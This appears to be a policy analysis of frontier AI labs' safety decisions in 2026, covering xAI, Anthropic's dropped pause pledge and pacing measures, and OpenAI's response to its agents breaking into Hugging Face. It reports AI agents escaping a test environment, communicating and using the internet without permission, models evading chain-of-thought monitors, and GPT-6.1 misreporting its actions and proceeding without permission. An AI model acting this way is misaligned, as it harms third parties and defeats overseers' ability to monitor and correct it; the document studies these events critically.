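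### Grok 4.7

SpaceX released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026, a week before news of the subpoena. At the launch, the company said the model had set records on two safety benchmarks, LatchBio and HackerBench, which measure how well a model blocks malicious requests in biology and hacking (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). xAI had offered nothing comparable when it released Grok 4 in July 2025.

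A record score shows only that Grok 4.7 did better than other models. It doesn't measure how often a determined user gets past the safeguards, or what the model could then do for that user, and neither benchmark covers images like Menin's. Deutscher's account of the launch mentions no model card. SpaceX may have published one, but it chose to advertise two benchmark scores.

### Competition, the owner or a weak organisation

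There is some evidence that competition drove xAI's decisions. Former employees complained that the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, and Musk said he had reorganised it to "improve speed of execution". In the complaint, Kim accuses Ba of putting rapid development ahead of safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a team that knows it is behind will take more risks than the leaders.

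But competition explains less than it seems to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were racing too, and they usually published something about safety. Hendrycks said xAI had already run safety tests. Writing them up would not have delayed Grok 4 by much, and xAI could have published the results a week after launch without losing customers to rivals. xAI also restricted its undressing tools within days once governments objected, so making them safer did not require a long delay.

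Musk's preferences explain the images better. Siddiqui and colleagues describe him repeatedly pushing in meetings for "user active seconds", a measure of the time people spent talking to Grok. xAI released flirtatious companions, relaxed its rules on sexual material and told staff to expect explicit content in their work. These product choices were deliberate and commercially successful. Grok's daily downloads rose 72% in the first weeks of January compared with December. Competition played a role, since xAI was partly trying to catch up with ChatGPT, but other labs that wanted more users did not try to attract them this way.

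Kim's complaint seems to conflict with this, because Kim says Musk wanted safety testing, but both accounts could be true. Musk has warned about extinction from AI for over a decade, and he might well want tests for biological weapons and still see limits on what Grok may say or draw as censorship.

If so, a weak organisation best explains what happened to the tests Musk did want. Two or three people could not have tested a frontier model thoroughly, built its safeguards and written a serious framework. xAI had shown signs of loose control even before Grok 4. In February 2025 Grok briefly blocked search results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed one employee who had changed Grok's instructions without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Later departures made things harder. By March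 2026 xAI had reportedly paused its largest AI project after the project's leader left (Fortune, 2026).

xAI chose the size of its safety team, however. It raised $20 billion in January 2026 and could have afforded dozens of safety researchers long before that. Musk controlled the company and its spending, so he is largely responsible for its weak safety work, even if Kim is right that Ba obstructed it. Pressure from rivals probably made this worse, but other labs hired safety staff and published reports under the same pressure, so xAI could have too.

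## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge, withheld model and delayed training run

xAI had only a handful of people working on AI safety, so its record can't show what competition does to a lab that tries to be careful. Anthropic's can. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company set out to build AI carefully and, by example, to push the rest of the industry to do the same. He calls this the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes how it works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

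Amodei admits that the strategy has a built-in conflict, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. He considers this a poor trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's own practices are badly inadequate.

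### The pledge before and after February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability, called AI Safety Levels, and the protections that models at each level would need. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The original policy stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

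Anthropic itself decided whether its protections were adequate, so the pledge was never an outside check. But it named a specific consequence, and anyone could later ask whether the company had honoured it. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pledge.

| | First policy, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If protections are not ready | Anthropic pauses training and deployment | No commitment to pause, and more flexible responses |
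| AI Safety Levels | The core of the policy | Notes in an appendix |
| Main procedures | A Responsible Scaling Officer and regular updates | A safety roadmap, and risk reports with rules for redactions and outside review |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". Its provisions for outside review are an improvement, because a reviewer may notice a problem that the company has missed or played down. But unlike the old rule, a critical review does not oblige Anthropic to stop training.

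Anthropic has also been revising the policy more often, with four versions in the first 29 months and five between February and July 2026, according to the changelog in a later edition. Many of these changes may have been minor, but a company that can rewrite its rules every few weeks is not tightly bound by them. Anthropic lists marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, so readers who want to see how Anthropic removed the pause pledge must compare the old and new texts themselves.

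### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic said it had hoped for an industry consensus on AI's risks, which never came. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In a statement to Business Insider, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

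In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on this kind of reasoning. He assumed that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic is one of three labs equally likely to get there first, the overall risk of disaster is about 33%. If Anthropic drops out, the risk rises to 40%, so by this reasoning it should stay in.

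But this calculation leaves out Anthropic's effect on its rivals. If its presence makes them hurry enough to raise their own risk from 40% to 50%, the overall risk is 40% whether Anthropic stays or leaves. If they hurry more than that, Anthropic increases the overall risk by staying. Amodei accepts that a leading company accelerates the field, so the argument depends on how large that effect is, and nobody has measured it. The calculation also assumes Anthropic stays as careful as before, which is harder to believe when it has just dropped a safety rule to keep up.

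Critics also reply that the pledge was meant to withstand pressure from rivals. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge in September 2023, six months after OpenAI released GPT-4. A promise to pause does little if it lapses whenever a rival refuses to pause too. A member of Anthropic's board defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the Odyssey, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens and that doing so would be a mistake.

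In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless. He asks why any other lab should make a pledge like this if Anthropic can't keep one.

Anthropic's explanation is unusually direct evidence for the race argument, because the lab itself named competition as a reason for removing a safety rule. The claim that competition led OpenAI to shorten its tests came mostly from anonymous sources. Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would not have helped. The removal does not show that Anthropic skipped any test or released a model that the old rule would have stopped.

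### Mythos Preview

According to Mowshowitz, many critics now expected Anthropic to avoid any safety measure that would interfere much with its business. In April 2026, however, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

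On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The public had waited about two months for this level of ability, while Anthropic built protections and some defenders got a head start. That is how gradual release should work, and it is close to what the old policy would have required before a wide release. Unlike the old policy, the delay did not limit training.

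Anthropic must have lost some sales by withholding Mythos, its best model, but it did not visibly suffer. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 47% on the second quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Second-quarter revenue had risen by about 144%. By these figures, revenue grew from roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when the company was withholding Mythos. A lab whose other products sell this well can afford to hold a model back, but a lab that is behind may not be able to.

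### The measures of November 2026

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In the second part of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced several steps by Anthropic.

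Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. The run was due to start in November and will now start in January at the earliest, at least six weeks late. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause has no end date (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Customers keep the models they already have (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

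The third measure concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had already moved dozens. The reassignment may matter more than the six weeks, because these employees had been making the company's models more capable.

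One of Amodei's legal proposals closely resembles the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February. He wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Such a law would require every American lab to stop where Anthropic once promised to stop alone. This is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave in February, but the rule would offer no protection until a government adopted it.

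### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

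The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays the pretraining run and continues its other research. In those six weeks its staff can look for better training methods, run smaller experiments and use AI to help with both. They can also give existing models more reinforcement learning, which makes them more capable without new pretraining. They can then apply what they learn to the large run when it starts in January. A complete halt to research would set Anthropic back at least 42 days, and the estimated setback from delaying only the pretraining run is about 6% of those 42 days.

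The figure is the middle of a range of outcomes from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The figure also depends on how labs make progress. The AI Futures Project expects AI to do more and more of the research itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's forecasters predicted that AI would probably be able to replace all of a lab's human researchers in 2027, unless labs or governments deliberately slowed down. Someone who thinks progress comes mainly from the largest training runs would expect a delay closer to six weeks.

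The 14-day wait looks more useful by the same method. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) separately applies the AI Futures Project's model to the waiting periods.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
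| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

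A short wait can add up because it applies again to each new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait, and Gould and Bostock point out that it is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait also assume that Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress, but so far the company has promised only an experiment.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, found the offer extremely small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an extremely dangerous system. Six waits of 14 days would delay that system by 84 days, and only if Anthropic did no other research during them. Amodei had hoped in the first essay that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

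If Lifland is right, the delay also sets Anthropic back less than Amodei suggests. The company may launch a product six weeks late, but it loses almost none of its research lead. The estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the time, though. The company said it wanted the time to improve security and alignment before training a more powerful model, and six weeks of work by reassigned engineers could make its weights much harder to steal. Outsiders would need to know what Anthropic planned to fix by January, and how much of it was done, to judge that.

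### Revenue, computing bills and shareholders

Launching the new model six weeks late would cost Anthropic far less than six weeks' revenue, because its current models remain on sale. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week, or nearly $8 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, for example, the delay would cost about $0.8 billion. An open-ended pause on releases could cost much more, especially if a rival launches a better model.

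Anthropic's spending commitments give it a strong reason to keep any pause short. Fortune reports that it has promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It also made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The company can pay these bills only if it keeps growing quickly, which requires new models. It chose to take on these commitments as part of its strategy of staying at the front of the field.

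Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November. They did not punish the delay, and the shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to ABC News. Investors may have liked the caution, or concluded that a company willing to wait must be comfortably ahead. They may also have been reacting to rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption, which Nolan reports had spread over the weekend and which the company had not confirmed. A single day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that the market forces labs to hurry.

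Amodei claims that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that it sometimes had less choice than it seemed. Dearnaley noted that OpenAI had also lost time to safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic could slow down with less fear of falling behind.

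### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The warning drew a surge of public attention to AI risk.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He largely shared Coxon's fear about where AI is heading, but they disagreed about whether a responsible person can keep building it. Hubinger's position makes sense if Anthropic will stop before its models become much more dangerous, but since February the company has had no general commitment to do so.

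Coxon was well informed and gave up a job, so the resignation is better evidence of real concern than a signature on an open letter. But the complaint, as the newsletter summarises it, was about the whole race to build more powerful AI, not a particular test that Anthropic had skipped or a release it had rushed. OpenAI's staff did make that kind of specific complaint about GPT-4o.

Other safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement. On the day of the company's stock market debut, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted the practice banned. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The training delay came within two weeks of the protest. Amodei called the delay proactive. Critics may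 have influenced it, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

### What Anthropic can reverse and outsiders can check

| Act | Cost to Anthropic | How easily it can reverse the act | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting Mythos Preview | About two months of wider sales | Easily, and it has since released a similar model | That the model was not on general sale |
| Delaying pretraining | A later product, but little lost research | It can start the run whenever it likes | Very little without access to the company |
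| Pausing general releases | Possibly large, if the pause lasts | It decides when the filters are good enough | That no new model appears, but not why |
| Waiting 14 days | Slower research after each new model | Easily, since it is only an experiment | Nothing without internal records |
| Moving more than 100 staff | Fewer people building models | Possible, but slow and disruptive | Little, unless staff speak |
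| Admitting outside evaluators | Less control over what outsiders learn | Possible, but people would notice | What the evaluators are free to publish |

The training delay is the hardest of the public promises to verify. Amodei announced it on the last day of November, and the public has only his word that the run had been due to start that month. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another, Jacob Young, replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false claim this public. That offers some protection, but only if an employee who knows the schedule is willing to risk their job.

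In September Anthropic gave some outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026). Amodei says they have started work and describes their access as similar to an employee's. Someone with that access could look up when the company had scheduled the training run, what its computers did instead, and whether anyone used a new model for research during the 14 days. However, Anthropic does not always welcome outsiders, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

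Labs have also begun to publish a measure that might help, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any later training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's losses over time and proposed that each lab promise not to pass certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. For instance, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay within its limit and still make its models much more capable.

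## OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach: pause, release and a withheld model

Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, whereas OpenAI had slowed down that summer after a very public one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI paused some of its training, released its most capable model and cancelled the release of the next one.

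### What OpenAI knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the company's own investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent sending messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after an outage, makes repairs, and hacking tests resume |
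| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the break-in publicly |
| 19 and 20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 7 August | OpenAI says its upcoming model, Astra, may have reached the Critical level for hacking |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and is holding its largest run |
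| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI places Astra at the Critical level |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 |

OpenAI had its first warning in May, about six weeks before the attack, but the team that noticed the agent did not set off a wider response. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents brought down an internal service. The security team closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service. But the leaders handling that incident didn't know the agents had been communicating with each other, and by 8 July the agents were doing so again.

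OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have caught the agents. They were already reading the chains of thought of models in many of its training runs and of most of its internal coding agents, which OpenAI considered the riskiest work, but it did not run them on these hacking tests. OpenAI later estimated that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is for the system it had by late August, not the one it had in July.

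Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data. Three days later, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI learned that its agents were the intruders.

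OpenAI then told the public within a day, but took longer to give details. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that, a week after the disclosure, Hugging Face had a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that models are now capable in so many ways that a company can lose track of any one of them. That may be true in general, but it is an odd explanation for this case, because the agents were taking a test of exactly the ability that OpenAI had underestimated.

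The breach differs from the hurried tests of GPT-4o. OpenAI was running the kind of test that critics want labs to run, and its account does not mention a deadline. But it was careless about the test conditions, because it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability without adding enough protection around them to make up for that.

### What the Preparedness Framework requires

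OpenAI's written rules for models with this much hacking ability were in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the version in force was dated 15 April. The framework covers three kinds of ability (biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. For a High model, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release and must protect the model from theft during development. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also have safeguards against severe harm during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

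OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. Because OpenAI writes the standards, it decides how long the halt lasts, and on a literal reading it could resume development once it had written them down. The separate duty to have working safeguards during development partly addresses this, but OpenAI judges those safeguards too. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

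In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one, but the update was late. On 18 August 2026, the company was still rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a kind of ability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) noted how much this differed from the earlier policy, under which OpenAI would not release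 any model above "medium" risk.

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI's at 9, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to just above 3 if it judged that the overall risk would not rise much. A rival with the same clause could not use OpenAI's move as a reason to go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. The clause therefore prevents labs from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but it lets the least careful frontier lab influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

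The reasoning behind the clause is that a lab adds little danger by selling something that criminals can already get elsewhere. This argument has some force when the danger is misuse, but almost none when a model acts on its own, because another company's badly controlled agents don't make OpenAI's any less likely to break into someone's servers. When OpenAI released Astra, it argued that its safeguards were good enough and did not rely on the clause.

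### Whether the breach met the Critical level

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported four days after the disclosure that several critics thought the models had already reached the Critical level, in which case OpenAI should have halted their development. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" they had. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

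A model can reach the Critical level for hacking by either of two routes. The critics have a stronger case on the one that involves a new kind of attack by a model given only a general goal. OpenAI had asked the agents to solve test exercises, and they attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The other route requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnson conceded that this might mean deeper control over a computer than the agents had shown.

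OpenAI could also have objected that Hugging Face may not count as a well-protected target. Another possible objection is that the definition describes what "a model" can do, and it is unclear whether that covers hundreds of agents pooling their work for days, some with far more computing power than OpenAI's customers can buy.

But OpenAI did not make these objections. It did not answer Nolan's question about the level, and a spokesperson promised a technical report instead. When OpenAI summarised that report a month later, it called the breach a "warning shot" and described its causes at length, but did not say which level the main model had reached. OpenAI came closest to answering on 1 September, when it wrote that Astra was the first model it was placing at the Critical level. Astra had not taken part in the breach, so this implies that OpenAI did not consider the models involved to be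 Critical, but it gave no reason.

The label had little practical importance for the main model, an internal research prototype, because OpenAI had by then shut it down and encrypted it. It mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the breach and which customers were already using. OpenAI rated Sol High. OpenAI believes its usual safeguards for customers would have prevented the breach, and it found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems. That is a fair reason for leaving Sol on sale, but it doesn't settle Sol's level, because the framework defines levels by what a model can do rather than how it behaves with safeguards on.

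A similar argument arose in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking. Critics said the company had left out safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which the framework requires for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. The framework mentions such autonomy in its description of the risk, but does not make it a condition of the requirement. Johnson argued that this defence no longer held in any case, because the agents in the breach had worked on their own for days.

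### The pause and Astra's release

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then restored this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Seetharaman of Reuters described this as a pause in "much of its model development". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower pause, and smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest run was on hold.

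Astra's test results gave OpenAI a separate reason for caution. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). From then on, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored the model whenever it used tools. Eleven days later, many Astra projects had still not met the new standard.

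OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra, however. Training and tests that met the new requirements continued. The company can reply that its promise to halt applies only to a model that has reached the Critical level, and that it did not conclude Astra had done so until 1 September. By then it considered the new safeguards sufficient, and four days earlier it had restarted the large training run, which was for future versions of Astra. The promise therefore never forced OpenAI to stop anything. A rule that takes effect only when a company concludes its model is Critical gives the company a reason to delay that conclusion. In this case, OpenAI did act on a suspicion more than three weeks before it was sure, as it was supposed to under the framework.

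Unlike a pause, the new safeguards are a continuing expense. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so work that would cost $100 million without monitoring would cost about $120 million with it. A lab that skipped the monitoring could spend that $20 million on making its models more capable. OpenAI said the pauses and repairs had also come at great cost, but gave no figure.

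OpenAI accepted these costs while its closest competitor carried on. Days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough and that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's decision shows that competition does not always prevent a lab from slowing down alone. But OpenAI was also under political pressure. Just over a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, according to TechSpot. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

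OpenAI released Astra 44 days after it disclosed the breach. The extra time seems to have made the model more resistant to misuse. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks aimed at getting help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might still catch requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

Monitoring is the weaker part of the case for release, because OpenAI was relying on it more heavily as it became less dependable. OpenAI's main lesson from the breach was that it should have been reading its agents' reasoning, and it made this compulsory for its strongest models. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the monitors when a test pushes it to.

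### Pachocki's warning

Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist raised this problem himself in *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". One of his reasons was that models have become much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning. He hoped researchers could improve the monitoring, but expected AI progress to depend more and more on whether labs could trust it.

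He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted governments or international bodies to turn documents like the Preparedness Framework into binding requirements, perhaps enforced by third-party auditors.

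It is striking that the chief scientist of a leading lab wrote this and included his own company. But the statement is less restrictive than it sounds, because "for much longer" sets no date and a lab could accept the whole sentence while training at a little below full speed. Pachocki, who helps decide how fast OpenAI moves, also made the race argument. He said OpenAI directs its research towards AI that can improve itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he did not think greatly accelerating such research was the right choice for the research community as a whole.

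His strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that people will need capable and trustworthy AI to protect themselves from other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. This is a better argument for giving strong models to defenders early, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done, than for releasing them quickly to the general public.

OpenAI's lobbying has not always matched Pachocki's proposals. New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat plans for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI said in September that it would push for common standards on when development should slow or stop. It may prefer a national or international rule to many different state ones, but a state audit would have arrived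 sooner.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. It cancelled the release on 28 September because its researchers had found problems in internal tests. In a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer giving up a new model for safety reasons.

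The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or had not done. She said it also more often went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead of releasing it.

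Withholding GPT-6.1 is much better evidence of restraint than the August pause. The public had not seen the model misbehave, and OpenAI could have launched it and promised improvements. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, the company promised that deception and similar faults could block a launch, and it visibly kept that promise with GPT-6.1. The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have a year earlier, though, because the company gave up only an upgrade. Its main product, GPT-6 Astra, was just 25 days old and still selling.

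OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). That bar is not in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets no limit on how often a model may mislead its users. xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty was far too loose, but anyone could read and criticise it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. Outsiders don't know what standard GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so they can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met it or OpenAI applied it less strictly.

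OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The dates partly support this, since customers who would have had an upgrade in October got one in November, a delay of weeks.

### Robinson's resignation

A few days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, David Robinson announced that he had left the company and said its "culture is broken". He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted frontier labs to work as rigorously as a nuclear plant.

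The safety employee who resigned from OpenAI mainly criticized its iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces a passage from TechCrunch in which he called this approach trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as models become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

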